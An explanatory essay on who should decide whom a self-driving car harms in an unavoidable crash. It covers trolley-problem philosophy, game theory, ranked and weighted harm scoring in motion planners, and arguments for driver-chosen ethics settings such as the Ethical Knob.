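# Who should decide whom a self-driving car harms: driver-set priority rules, common rules and equilibrium

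## The crash dilemma and the terms used to discuss it

A self-driving car is a car driven by software. Some collisions will happen however good the software is, because the car is heavy and fast and cannot always stop in time, and because the software can only estimate what pedestrians, cyclists, animals and human drivers will do next. In a few of these collisions the car can still steer, and its direction determines who gets hurt. The ethics of crashes is the study of what the software should do at that point and who should decide it. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, dates the first papers on the subject in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014. In March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

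Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who want one common rule for every car, describe a self-driving car in a tunnel that can no longer avoid a crash. It can hit a school bus, push a passing car into the tunnel wall, or steer into the wall itself and kill its own passenger. Handing the wheel to the passenger would rarely help, because people take too long to switch their attention to the road, as Nyholm and Smids (2016) point out in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. The car's response therefore depends on software written earlier by someone who may not have foreseen this situation. Some doubt that cars will face such choices at all. Davnall (2019), for example, holds in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that an emergency stop is in effect always the best response.

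### From trolleys to cars

Moral philosophers had been arguing over cases like this for decades. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one where the tram will kill five workmen and one where it will kill a single workman. She compared him with a judge faced with rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it, and can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. Each choice trades one life for five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing someone. Foot explained this by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, which are generally less strict. The driver will injure somebody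 whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a passer-by standing next to a switch. If this bystander does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die. Thomson thought that he may throw the switch, which would mean that killing one is not always worse than letting five die. Yet a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, and nobody may push a fat man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses "the trolley problem" in the strict sense, to mean the problem of explaining why these verdicts differ, although many writers use the phrase for the cases themselves.

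Thomson's own answer in 1985 was that the bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and that he does so by turning a trolley, which in itself violates nobody's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. The tunnel case does not fit neatly into this test, because steering into the next lane looks like throwing the switch, but shoving a car in that lane into a wall looks much more like shoving the man.

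Most writing on cars uses simpler cases than the tunnel. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, take three from the psychologists and economists Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan:

- Several pedestrians are in the car's path, and it can save them only by swerving into one passer-by.
- One pedestrian is in the car's path, and it can save that person only by a swerve that kills its own passenger.
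- Several pedestrians are in the car's path, and again only a swerve that kills the passenger will save them.

The passer-by case is Foot's tram problem with a car in place of the tram. When the passenger may die, the person at risk is in the car and may have chosen its instructions. Most trolley cases include no one in that position.

In a 2008 article, which Shaver (2011) reconstructs and criticises in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Thomson gave the bystander a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not demand that sacrifice, but she argued that if he declines to make it, he cannot decently impose it on the man on the side track, so he must let the five die. She also concluded that the ordinary bystander, who has no third option, should leave the switch alone. Shaver replies that what a person can decently feel entitled to do differs from what he is permitted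 to do. Someone who would refuse a blackened toenail to save five lives is in no position to demand that a stranger accept one, but he should still blacken the stranger's toenail to save the five, because their lives outweigh that injury.

How much of this applies to the tunnel case depends on whether the passenger is more like the bystander or the driver. In 2008 Thomson still held that a tram driver must turn towards the one man, because otherwise he himself kills five. She left open whether a blameless driver who could also sacrifice himself may toss a coin. A passenger in a car about to hit a bus seems more like the driver, though he is not steering.

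### Choosing before the crash

A human driver in the tunnel would react by braking, freezing or swerving, and few people would blame her for getting it wrong in half a second. An ethics setting is a rule or weight, fixed before any accident, that determines how the car chooses between harms to different people. Whoever fixes it cannot use lack of time as an excuse. Nyholm and Smids stress that the morally important decision comes at the planning stage, when citizens, lawyers, engineers and manufacturers can all take part and consider anything they think relevant. These groups must also decide who will be responsible for a crash, a question that trolley cases exclude by stipulation.

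A driver who stays on course and hits several pedestrians can say that she let an accident happen, whereas swerving would have meant actively killing the passer-by. Contissa and colleagues argue that this defence does not apply when the car's response is set in advance, because an instruction to stay on course is as deliberate as an instruction to swerve.

The same instruction also applies to every crash of its kind, in every car that carries it, so it is more like a policy than a single act. Nyholm and Smids credit an anonymous reviewer with the idea that minimising the expected number of deaths may be the right standard for a programmer but the wrong one for judging a driver in an emergency. They also cite Gogoll and Müller's observation that programmers can revise a setting over time, while the trolley driver cannot change his choice once he has made it.

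Uncertainty also changes the problem. Nyholm and Smids describe a self-driving car with five passengers and a heavy truck that suddenly leaves its lane and heads for them. The car can take the collision or swerve onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The case resembles a trolley problem, except that the software does not know what the truck weighs, whether its driver will brake at the last moment, how slippery the road is, whether the five are wearing seat belts, or whether the man will step out of the way. People who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill him may well accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five.

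Such comparisons usually use expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, added up over the people exposed. Contissa and colleagues give an example in which swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 0.9 probability of killing a third party. If only deaths count, and the two people count equally, the expected harm is 0.5 deaths for swerving and 0.9 for staying on course, so a car that minimises expected harm swerves. If the third party's probability of death were 0.4 instead, the car would stay on course toward the third party.

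Foot's driver and Thomson's original bystander are safe whatever they do. On the road, as Gogoll and Müller note, nearly everyone involved runs some risk, including the people who choose. A person who picks the setting for her own car also knows that she will usually be inside when it takes effect. When she is on foot, her safety depends on settings that other people picked.

### Personal, mandatory and no ethics settings

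Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the main options, borrowing two of the names from Gogoll and Müller. With a personal ethics setting, the owner or passenger chooses. With a mandatory ethics setting, the state requires the same setting in every car. A car with no ethics setting has no rule for choosing one human life over another. In the tunnel, such a car would still brake and hit something, but nobody would have ranked the bus, the passing car and the passenger beforehand.

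Bracanović also assumes that personal settings will mostly protect the passenger and that a mandatory setting will treat everyone impartially. These are guesses about what people and governments would choose. They don't follow from the definitions, because an owner could set her car to sacrifice her and a state could require every car to protect its passengers.

This scheme does not include manufacturers. Contissa and colleagues expect that if manufacturers chose, the market would push them towards protecting passengers, who buy or rent the cars. Mixed arrangements are also possible. Nyholm raises the idea of common limits within which an owner may be more altruistic than others have to be.

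### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Because each person's safety depends partly on other people's settings, much of the argument uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a list of options for each player, and payoffs, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each player. For example, suppose two fishing crews share a lake. Without knowing what the other will do, each crew either holds back or overfishes. The table gives the season's profit in thousands of dollars, with crew A's figure first.

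| | Crew B holds back | Crew B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Crew A overfishes** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A earns 6 by overfishing and 4 by holding back. If B overfishes, A earns 2 by overfishing and nothing by holding back. Overfishing is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B is in the same position, so both crews overfish and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant strategy leads to an outcome worse for all than mutual restraint. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* uses the same pair of outcomes, $4 each against $2 each, for its prisoner's dilemma.

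Overfishing by both crews is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Such an outcome is stable but may still be bad for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether real people would learn to reach the equilibrium, so in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who used it to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

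If overfishing by both crews instead destroys the stock and costs each of them 2, the bottom right cell reads −2, −2 and the rest of the table stays the same. Neither crew then has a dominant strategy, because against a crew that overfishes it is better to hold back and earn nothing than to lose 2. This is a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and the worst outcome follows if neither does. It has two equilibria in which one crew overfishes and the other holds back, and the crews disagree about which of them is better. In a third equilibrium, each crew chooses at random. With these payoffs, each overfishes half the time and earns 2 on average, and they destroy the stock one season in four.

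The prisoner's dilemma and chicken need different remedies. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a crew that cares only about profit will overfish even if it is certain its neighbour will hold back, so trust does not help and the crews need an enforceable rule. In chicken, a crew that believes its neighbour will overfish holds back, so the advantage goes to the crew that first commits to overfishing and makes that commitment known. Gogoll and Müller argue that personal ethics settings would put drivers in a prisoner's dilemma, but whether this is true depends on the payoffs.

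### What it would mean to resolve the dilemma

People can mean different things when they say that a proposal resolves the crash dilemma. An engineer may mean that the car has an instruction for every case it can meet. This is a modest standard, since a car that always turned left would meet it, but some settings don't meet it on their own. Contissa and colleagues propose a dial with which the passenger weighs her own life against the lives of others. The dial doesn't help when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, because no passenger is at risk, so they add a separate rule that the car then minimises deaths. When the dial is at its impartial position and the choice is between one pedestrian and one passenger, the two lives count equally, and the car needs a default or a random draw.

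A legislator may care more about whether someone entitled to decide has decided. Courts and elections often settle questions this way, and the losing side often accepts the result without thinking it correct. With cars, it is hard to say who is entitled to decide. Owners have an obvious claim to decide about risks to their own lives, but a much weaker claim to decide about risks to pedestrians. Nyholm and Smids add that giving owners the right to choose would itself require a joint decision by the various parties with a stake in traffic.

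On the most demanding reading, resolving the dilemma requires giving the person harmed a reason for the harm that they have grounds to accept. Thomson saw that this is hard even when acting would save more people. In her trolley case, the man on the side track did not offer his life for the five; "the bystander volunteered it for him". She was not persuaded by the reply that track workers accept such risks when they take the job, because nobody asks them to and turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if all six people were young children. In 1985 she leaned towards the view that the bystander may throw the switch but still wrongs the man by doing so, which would mean that a permissible act can leave its victim with a fair complaint.

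A law can give a car an instruction with proper authority and still lack justification. Suppose that a parliament orders every car in a situation like the one in the tunnel to push the lighter vehicle into the wall. The parliament has the authority to give that instruction, but the family in the lighter car could still ask why they should be the ones harmed, and the weight of their car does little to justify the choice.

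## How a ranked list of harms is written into a car's software

Engineers must turn an order such as "push the lighter vehicle into the wall" into arithmetic before a car can follow it. The software works out where the car could go, estimates how each path would affect each person, scores the results and picks the path with the best score. Engineers make most of the ethical choices when they design the scoring, but they make some earlier, when they decide what counts as an injury and which paths the software may consider.

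### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

Planners that rank harms usually rely on model predictive control. The software uses a simplified model of how the car moves to simulate what different combinations of steering and braking would do over the next few seconds. It picks the best plan, carries out only the first moment of it, then reads the sensors again and makes a new plan. The planner in *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) looks four seconds ahead and plans again every 0.1 seconds. A car heading for a crash therefore makes many decisions, each with newer information but less room to maneuver.

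For every candidate plan, the software predicts how other road users will move and estimates the probability of hitting each of them. It also needs to know how badly a collision would hurt them. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, use a simple formula for the harm to one person:

harm = vulnerability × change in velocity during the collision

The vulnerability figure depends on the type of road user and how the collision happens. It puts harm to everyone on a common scale, based on the probability of serious injury, so the same jolt can count for more when it happens to a pedestrian than to someone in a car. The software uses these harm figures and the collision probabilities to calculate each person's expected harm from each manoeuvre.

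Evans and colleagues also attach an ethical weight to each person's claim to safety, which may depend on, for example, age group or type of road user. In ordinary driving, a higher weight makes the car slow down or leave more space. If every available manoeuvre ends in a collision, the program ignores progress and comfort and compares only the harms.

One of Evans and colleagues' decision rules also excludes some manoeuvres before the car compares its options. Even in an emergency, the car must obey the traffic code and must not endanger people who did not help cause the emergency, so it may never drive onto the pavement. Under this rule, the car in Nyholm and Smids's truck case would not hit the elderly man, however many passengers it carried. Evans and colleagues deny that any of this makes the car a moral agent, because it only calculates with the weights and the rule that people choose.

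### Weighted sums and rankings

Once the software has a harm figure for each person, it can compare manoeuvres in two main ways. With a weighted sum, it multiplies each harm by a weight, adds the results and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. With a lexicographic ordering, it ranks the harms and chooses the manoeuvre that does better on the highest-ranked harm where the two differ, so a lower-ranked harm matters only if the manoeuvres tie exactly on every harm above it.

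The two methods can give very different results. In this invented example, the car can brake in a straight line or swerve, and the weighted sum gives harm to the pedestrian ten times the weight of harm to the passenger.

| | Pedestrian's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake straight** | 0.020 | 0.01 | 10 × 0.020 + 0.01 = 0.21 |
| **Swerve** | 0.019 | 0.60 | 10 × 0.019 + 0.60 = 0.79 |

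Under a strict pedestrian-first ranking, the car swerves, because the pedestrian's risk is 0.019 if it swerves and 0.020 if it brakes. Swerving lowers the pedestrian's risk by 1 in 1,000 and raises the passenger's by 590 in 1,000. Under the weighted sum, the car brakes, and it would swerve only if the pedestrian counted more than 590 times as much as the passenger. Few people who say that pedestrians should come first have a trade like this in mind, but a strict ranking commits them to it and to worse ones.

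Engineers still have practical reasons for ranking. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that the right weights vary greatly between scenarios and that people easily misread them. With a ranking, the important objectives dominate without any tuning. A ranking also suits many of the conflicts a car meets. Penlington and colleagues call avoiding a collision "incomparably more important" than obeying a traffic rule, and hardly anyone would want a car to hit a person to stay in its lane. The case for a strict ranking is much weaker when both items are risks of death.

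The standard way to apply a ranked list of harms is to solve one minimisation problem per rank. The software first finds the lowest achievable value of the top harm. It then minimises the second harm, considering only manoeuvres that achieve that value, and continues down the list in the same way.

### Ranked obstacles at Waterloo

Amir Khajepour's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada built several planners of this kind. An early version, described in *A Potential Field-Based Model Predictive Path-Planning Controller for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Rasekhipour, Khajepour and colleagues, 2016), surrounded obstacles with potential fields, which penalized a path more the closer it came to an obstacle. Different obstacles and road regulations could have different fields, according to their importance. This gave some higher penalties than others but did not rank them strictly. In simulation,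 the car avoided the obstacles and observed the regulations.

*Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rasekhipour, 2017), a doctoral thesis, sorts obstacles into those that the car can cross and those that it cannot, with a different potential function for each group. It ranks the ones that the car cannot cross by crash cost, meaning the injury or damage that hitting them might cause. Avoiding each of these obstacles is a constraint on the car's path. When a crash is unavoidable, the car cannot satisfy every constraint and has to relax at least one. The controller chooses which by lexicographic optimisation. It keeps the violation of the top-ranked constraint as small as it can, then does the same for the next, so the car hits a low-ranked obstacle if it can reach one.

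The controller has to run in real time, so Rasekhipour simplified the problem by treating the car, its tyres and the obstacles as linear. This rules out some paths that a real car could take. He developed an iterative method that recovers some of them, but in an emergency a car could still hit somebody simply because the approximation left out a path that avoided them. He tested the controller in simulation with a detailed vehicle model, then on a test vehicle to confirm that it could run fast enough.

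In 2020 Wang, Khajepour and three colleagues presented what they called an ethical decision-making platform, which also combines lexicographic optimisation with model predictive control. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes the same type of design, in which the planner ranks road users and reduces the collision risk to each in order of rank.

The Engineer, a British trade magazine, reported on another Waterloo system, designed to limit the damage when a crash is inevitable. Its first rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians. After that, it takes into account relative speeds, collision angles, and differences in mass and vehicle type. The researchers did not try to settle whether a car should put its own occupants first or count everyone equally, and Khajepour said that carmakers and regulators would have to resolve such questions. But the pedestrian rule already partly settles this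 one, because it puts the pedestrian ahead of the occupants when the alternative is hitting a wall.

### Rulebooks and the search for a single score

Censi and colleagues proposed a more general format, the rulebook. Each rule in it gives every possible path a number for how badly that path breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The rulebook adds an order of importance. Penlington and colleagues used five rules, in this order:

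1. Avoid collisions and keep a clearance.
2. Stay on the correct carriageway.
3. Obey the speed limit.
4. Arrive at the destination at the specified time.
5. Keep to the lane.

Their order is complete, but a rulebook may leave some rules unranked against each other. As Halder and colleagues note, the software can then find several paths, none better than the others, and something outside the rulebook has to choose among them.

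None of these five rules distinguishes one person from another. Somebody would have to split the collision rule by victim or by severity to turn such a rulebook into a harm-priority rule. Halder and colleagues work through an example in which a car has to pass a broken-down vehicle. Their first rule records only whether there is a collision, and their second concerns making progress. If every path led to a collision, all the paths would tie on the first rule, and the car would choose whom to hit by how much progress each path allowed. The example was not meant for that situation. In their framework, a human operator or an automated check should approve any deliberate rule-breaking, and without approval the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

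Solving a separate problem for each rank takes time, and a car may need to plan ten to a hundred times a second, so engineers would like a single score that gives the same answer as the ranking. Penlington and colleagues cite a 1954 proof by the economist Gérard Debreu that no such score exists when the harms can take any value. Each possible pedestrian risk would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the scores for all the passenger risks that might go with it, and there are more possible pedestrian risks than there are stretches that don't overlap.

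Their own method approximates the ranking with a weighted sum whose weights change during the calculation. The rules count for similar amounts at first, but each rule's weight then shrinks relative to that of the rule above it, so the sum eventually puts any given pair of paths in the ranked order. In the invented example, this happens once the pedestrian's weight passes 590. If the two pedestrian risks differed by only 0.0001, the weight would have to pass 5,900. The weights have to keep changing because no fixed weight is large enough for every pair.

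The gradual start also corrects a weakness of working rank by rank. A solver that looks only at the top rule may settle on a path that satisfies it reasonably well but leaves no good way to satisfy the rules below. Penlington and colleagues compared the new method with the rank-by-rank method in simulations using recorded traffic. The two tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, but the rank-by-rank method left the road and stopped in two. In 15 versions of a scenario in which another vehicle cuts in and brakes, the rank-by-rank method stayed behind that vehicle every time. The new method changed lanes in 14 and had the better result in 13. In the other two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit once and ended up on the shoulder once.

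The proven guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The method converges to a point where small changes no longer improve the top rule, but that point may not be the best one. In a simple test problem with two rules, the calculation reached the correct ranked answer from only 2.5% of starting points when the weights changed quickly, and from all of them when the weights changed slowly. Two cars with the same rulebook could therefore behave differently if their programmers tuned the solver differently.

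In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked when fixed weights are good enough. Their company, Torc Robotics, is a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck. A common shortcut is to separate the weights widely, for instance 100 for safety, 10 for legal rules and 1 for comfort. The researchers proved that fixed weights, however widely separated, reproduce the ranking only if they fit the trade-offs available at that moment, as a weight above 590 does in the invented example. They could calculate weights for eleven types of driving scenario, and in nine of these the weights were nearly equal.

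In simulated driving, no single set of these weights stayed valid throughout an episode, and the typical set had stopped working by the next moment that Hajieghrary and colleagues sampled. They also proved that if the penalty grows with the square of a violation, no finite weight will in general reproduce the ranking exactly when rules conflict. A very small violation then adds almost no penalty, so the software always allows a small violation, and making the weight ten times as large only cuts it to about a tenth. They suggest using the weighted sum with a monitor that switches to the slower method when the weights fail, although their monitor caught only some of the failures.

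A law requiring cars to put pedestrians first would not fully determine what the cars do. Two manufacturers could both comply with it and still produce cars that behave differently in the same crash.

### Tolerance bands

The car in the invented example swerves because of a difference of 0.001. Halder and colleagues describe the same flaw with costs of 3.005 and 3.006 on the first objective. The option with the lower first cost wins even if its cost on the second objective is 100 instead of 2. They fix this by sorting each cost into bands and comparing only the bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h can then count as the same violation, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as a worse one.

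Suppose the car sorts pedestrian risk into bands 0.01 wide. Both 0.019 and 0.020 fall into the band that runs from just above 0.01 up to 0.02, so the manoeuvres tie on pedestrian risk. The car then compares the passenger's risk and brakes. Because bands give each harm a limited number of values, the software can also combine the harms into a single score by using the band numbers as digits. Pedestrian band 2 and passenger band 7 make 27, which is worse than any score starting with 1. Halder and colleagues do this with blocks of binary digits.

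The position of the edges also matters, because with an edge at 0.0195 the two manoeuvres would fall into different bands and the car would swerve again. A programmer could drop the fixed edges and treat any two risks within 0.005 of each other as equal, but then the ranking can become circular. For example, three manoeuvres might have pedestrian risks of 0.020, 0.016 and 0.012 and passenger risks of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.30. The first ranks above the second and the second above the third, because in each pair the pedestrian risks count as equal and the passenger risk is lower. Yet the third ranks above the first, because its pedestrian risk is 0.008 lower. Another method avoids this problem by finding the lowest pedestrian risk, keeping every manoeuvre within 0.005 of it, and choosing the safest of those for the passenger. Here it picks the second manoeuvre. If the third were unavailable, it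 would pick the first, so removing an option the car would not have chosen can still change whom it endangers.

No engineering test can settle how wide the tolerance should be. Suppose this third method allows a margin of 0.05. In another case, braking gives the pedestrian a 0.060 risk of death and the passenger 0.010, while swerving gives them 0.020 and 0.011. The pedestrian's two risks differ by less than the margin, so the car treats them as equal and brakes because that is slightly safer for the passenger. This triples the pedestrian's risk to reduce the passenger's by one in a thousand. Within the margin, the ranking has become a strict passenger-first rule. A margin of 0.005 would prevent this and still produce the sensible answer in the first example, but the same fault would occur on a smaller scale with some other pair of manoeuvres.

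The weighted sum with a weight of ten handles both examples well. Its drawback is that someone has to state openly that a pedestrian counts ten times as much as a passenger, and defend that number. A tolerance also implies relative weights, but they vary from case to case and nobody has to write them down. If drivers choose the ranking and manufacturers choose the tolerance, a driver who selects "pedestrians first" may not know the number that determines how her car behaves in a crash.

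### What the injury estimates depend on

All of these methods take the risk figures as given. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) shows how such figures can be produced. In its simulated case, a car with two occupants brakes and can either hit a rigid barrier or steer into two pedestrians. To estimate the harm to the occupants, the software uses the car's mass and its speed at impact to calculate how far the front will crumple. The paper treats the risk to them as low up to 0.59 metres, the depth of the crumple zone, and as high beyond that. Passengers add to the car's mass, so the number of people on board affects how severe the crash is as well as how many people are at risk.

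They predict pedestrians' injuries from impact speed alone. They list age and the size or type of the vehicle as further influences on injury, but hold both fixed to simplify the modelling and the ethics. One curve they use relates speed to the risk of death for a 40-year-old, so it would be inaccurate for an 80-year-old. Including age would improve the prediction, but the car would then tend to steer towards the younger of two pedestrians facing the same impact.

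A planner can even be given the wrong statistic. It needs the chance that a person hit at a given speed will be severely injured, not the share of severe injuries that happen at that speed. In a British sample of 108 collisions that Pickering and Burnham report, about a third of severe injuries happened below 30 km/h. But 85% of the collisions happened below 50 km/h, so lower speeds account for many injuries partly because they account for most collisions.

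The software also has to predict the impact speed. In Pickering and Burnham's scenario, a car starts at 20 metres per second, brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared and reaches its target after 10 metres, at about 17.3 metres per second. If a wet road limited braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car would hit at about 18.4 metres per second, with 13% more energy. The two pedestrian risks in the invented example differ by only about 5%.

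An error that affects only one path, such as a wrong guess about which way the pedestrian will step, can reverse the order of the two risks, while an error that raises both equally cannot. Under the strict ranking, the car changes its choice if the estimate of the pedestrian's risk from braking is off by slightly more than 0.001. If the car treats pedestrian risks within 0.005 of the lowest as equal, the error has to exceed 0.004 to change the choice. Under the weighted sum, the choice would change only if the estimate rose from 0.020 to above 0.078. Because the planner starts again every fraction of a second, a car using a strict ranking with noisy estimates could begin a swerve and then abandon it.

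Tolksdorf (2026) deals with part of this problem by including uncertainty about where pedestrians are, and where they will go, in the risk estimate used to choose a manoeuvre. Real-world tests showed that this improved safety and that evasive steering can avoid some collisions that emergency braking cannot. The steering result is some evidence against Davnall's view that an emergency stop is in effect always best, although it concerns avoiding a crash, not choosing whom to hit. Better handling of uncertainty also gives engineers a minimum for the tolerance. If a car can estimate a pedestrian's risk only to within 0.005, it has no grounds for treating 0.019 and 0.020 as different. A tolerance much wider than the measurement error needs a moral justification.

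## The case for letting the driver choose

Engineers choose the ranking, the weights and the tolerance unless a law or a menu gives those choices to others. Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, thinks many of them belong to the person in the car. He argued this in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), published on the robotics news site Robohub, using a simpler tunnel case than Gogoll and Müller's. A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

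### The medical analogy

Millar calls this a "deeply personal moral problem" for the person in the car, similar to an end-of-life decision. Doctors no longer make such decisions for their patients. A cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether anyone should try to restart her heart. A doctor who overrides her is being paternalistic, and Millar thinks an engineer who decides for the driver how the car will respond is too. He thinks no single answer is right for everybody, but the engineer has to act as though one were. A very old driver might always want to die in place of a child. A committed animal lover might choose the wall even to spare a deer, and perhaps most people would not swerve at all. Millar considers all of these choices reasonable.

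A year later Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, explained why a machine's settings raise the same issue as a doctor's orders. In medicine, a proxy decides for a patient who cannot decide for herself, and should decide as she would have. An implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart of a patient in cardiac arrest, can take over part of that role. While it is on, it will try to resuscitate her, so whoever controls the switch has already decided whether to resuscitate her. Millar applied the same reasoning to cars. If Google's engineers program a car always to protect its passenger, the car acts on Google's behalf, which he considered paternalistic even if the passenger would have chosen the same thing.

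The analogy requires the driver's choice to meet the standard of informed consent. A patient gives informed consent only if she understands the consequences, is under no pressure, has a reasonably full set of options and can change her mind later. Millar therefore wants users to switch on morally important modes themselves, and he distrusts default settings that nobody has explained to them. By this standard, a driver who picks "pedestrians first" without knowing the tolerance behind it has not made an informed choice. Millar also accepts that asking about every possible crash would delay a technology that could save many lives. Designers should ask only when the question is serious enough, much as doctors take consent for granted in minor matters.

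### Moral disagreement

Millar's argument depends on the claim that the mountain-road case has no right answer. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, Roger Crisp points out that Millar still rules out some settings, since he thinks it would be absurd to allow a car that swerves only to avoid males. If some settings are plainly wrong, it is odd that none of the others is better than the rest. Crisp prefers the simpler view that there is a right answer somewhere within a range but nobody knows which it is, so individuals should choose for themselves within that range.

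*Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (2020) bases the case on autonomy, the authority to make decisions that matter to one's own life. It treats autonomy as valuable in itself, so a setting that users can change is worth having however they set it. Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), engineers at the University of Sheffield, give a more political reason in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*: if a body of ethics experts decided the programming, the public may not agree with its conclusions. They compare the question to abortion and immigration, which have long been debated and on which countries have passed different laws.

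The examples of immigration and abortion do little to support the argument. No country lets each citizen set her own immigration policy, and opponents of abortion deny that it is a private choice because they believe it harms somebody else. Disagreement is a strong reason to leave a question to individuals when each can act on her own view without imposing it on others, as with religion or diet, but a driver on the mountain road who acts on her view may impose it on the child.

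Uncertainty about the right answer may even favour a common rule. Crisp observes that some people think it would be wrong to hit the child, while few think it would be wrong for a driver to give up her own life. He argues that a driver who wants to minimise her chance of doing wrong should therefore swerve, and that cars should likewise sacrifice their users rather than innocent people in the road. He makes an exception for people who step out on purpose to make the car swerve. One reader replied that people approve of the driver's sacrifice because it goes beyond her duty, and that few would approve of forcing it on her. This reply helps Millar because, if it is right, killing a passenger to save a child is morally different when the passenger chose the setting.

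### Wider acceptance

The knob's inventors, Contissa and colleagues, expect that many people would refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting, and would then lose the safety that the cars offer. They hope that buyers who can match the car to their own convictions may be readier to accept it. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, use the term "utility paradox" for the problem that a rule meant to minimise deaths in collisions could increase deaths overall by keeping people in ordinary cars. Respondents to their surveys in Britain and Japan were less willing to buy a car with a mandated setting than one that offered a choice.

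Suppose, as an invented example, that a country would have 1,000 road deaths a year if people did all the driving and 100 if software did. Each percentage point of traffic that switched to self-driving cars would then prevent about nine deaths. If personal settings led to 20 more deaths a year than a harm-minimising rule, they would still save lives overall if they got more than about two extra percentage points of traffic to switch. Unavoidable crashes with a real choice of victim are rare, so even a small increase in sales could outweigh any extra deaths the settings cause in those crashes.

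The argument depends on an accurate forecast of what people will buy. It doesn't support driver choice alone, because a different mandatory setting might also raise uptake, as Takaguchi and colleagues note. If buyers mainly want protection, they would buy self-driving cars without a choice of setting if the law made every car protect its passengers. The argument would also lose its force if a government banned human driving, because nobody could then go back to an ordinary car. Pedestrians have to accept these cars too, and sales don't measure their objections.

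### The Ethical Knob

Contissa and colleagues first describe a knob with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode, everyone counts equally and the car minimises deaths. With one passenger and several pedestrians at risk, only the egoistic car saves the passenger. With one passenger and one pedestrian at risk, the altruistic car saves the pedestrian, the egoistic car saves the passenger, and the impartial car needs a tie-break. The passenger could change the mode from trip to trip, for instance when she has a child on board. Contissa and colleagues also suggest extending egoistic mode to protect the passenger's family.

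Fixed modes like these assume that the car knows who will die. For uncertain cases, the knob becomes a continuous dial. Its position, x, is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on the life of a third party, meaning anyone outside the car. The car multiplies each person's weight by that person's risk of death, and takes the course with the lower result:

- weighted harm of swerving = x × passenger's risk if the car swerves
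- weighted harm of holding course = (1 − x) × third party's risk if it does not

Suppose the passenger sets x to 0.6, swerving gives her a 0.5 risk of death, and holding course gives the third party a 0.9 risk. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and holding course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the third party's risk were 0.7, holding course would score 0.28 and the car would hold course. An impartial car, with x at 0.5, would still swerve, because 0.5 is less than 0.7.

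The car's choices depend on the ratio of the weights, x ÷ (1 − x), which measures how much the passenger's life counts relative to the third party's. This ratio also determines the largest risk the car will impose on its passenger to prevent a certain death outside the car.

| Dial position x | Passenger's life counts | Largest risk to the passenger to prevent a certain death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 time | 100% |
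| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 times | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9 times | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 times | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 1.0% |

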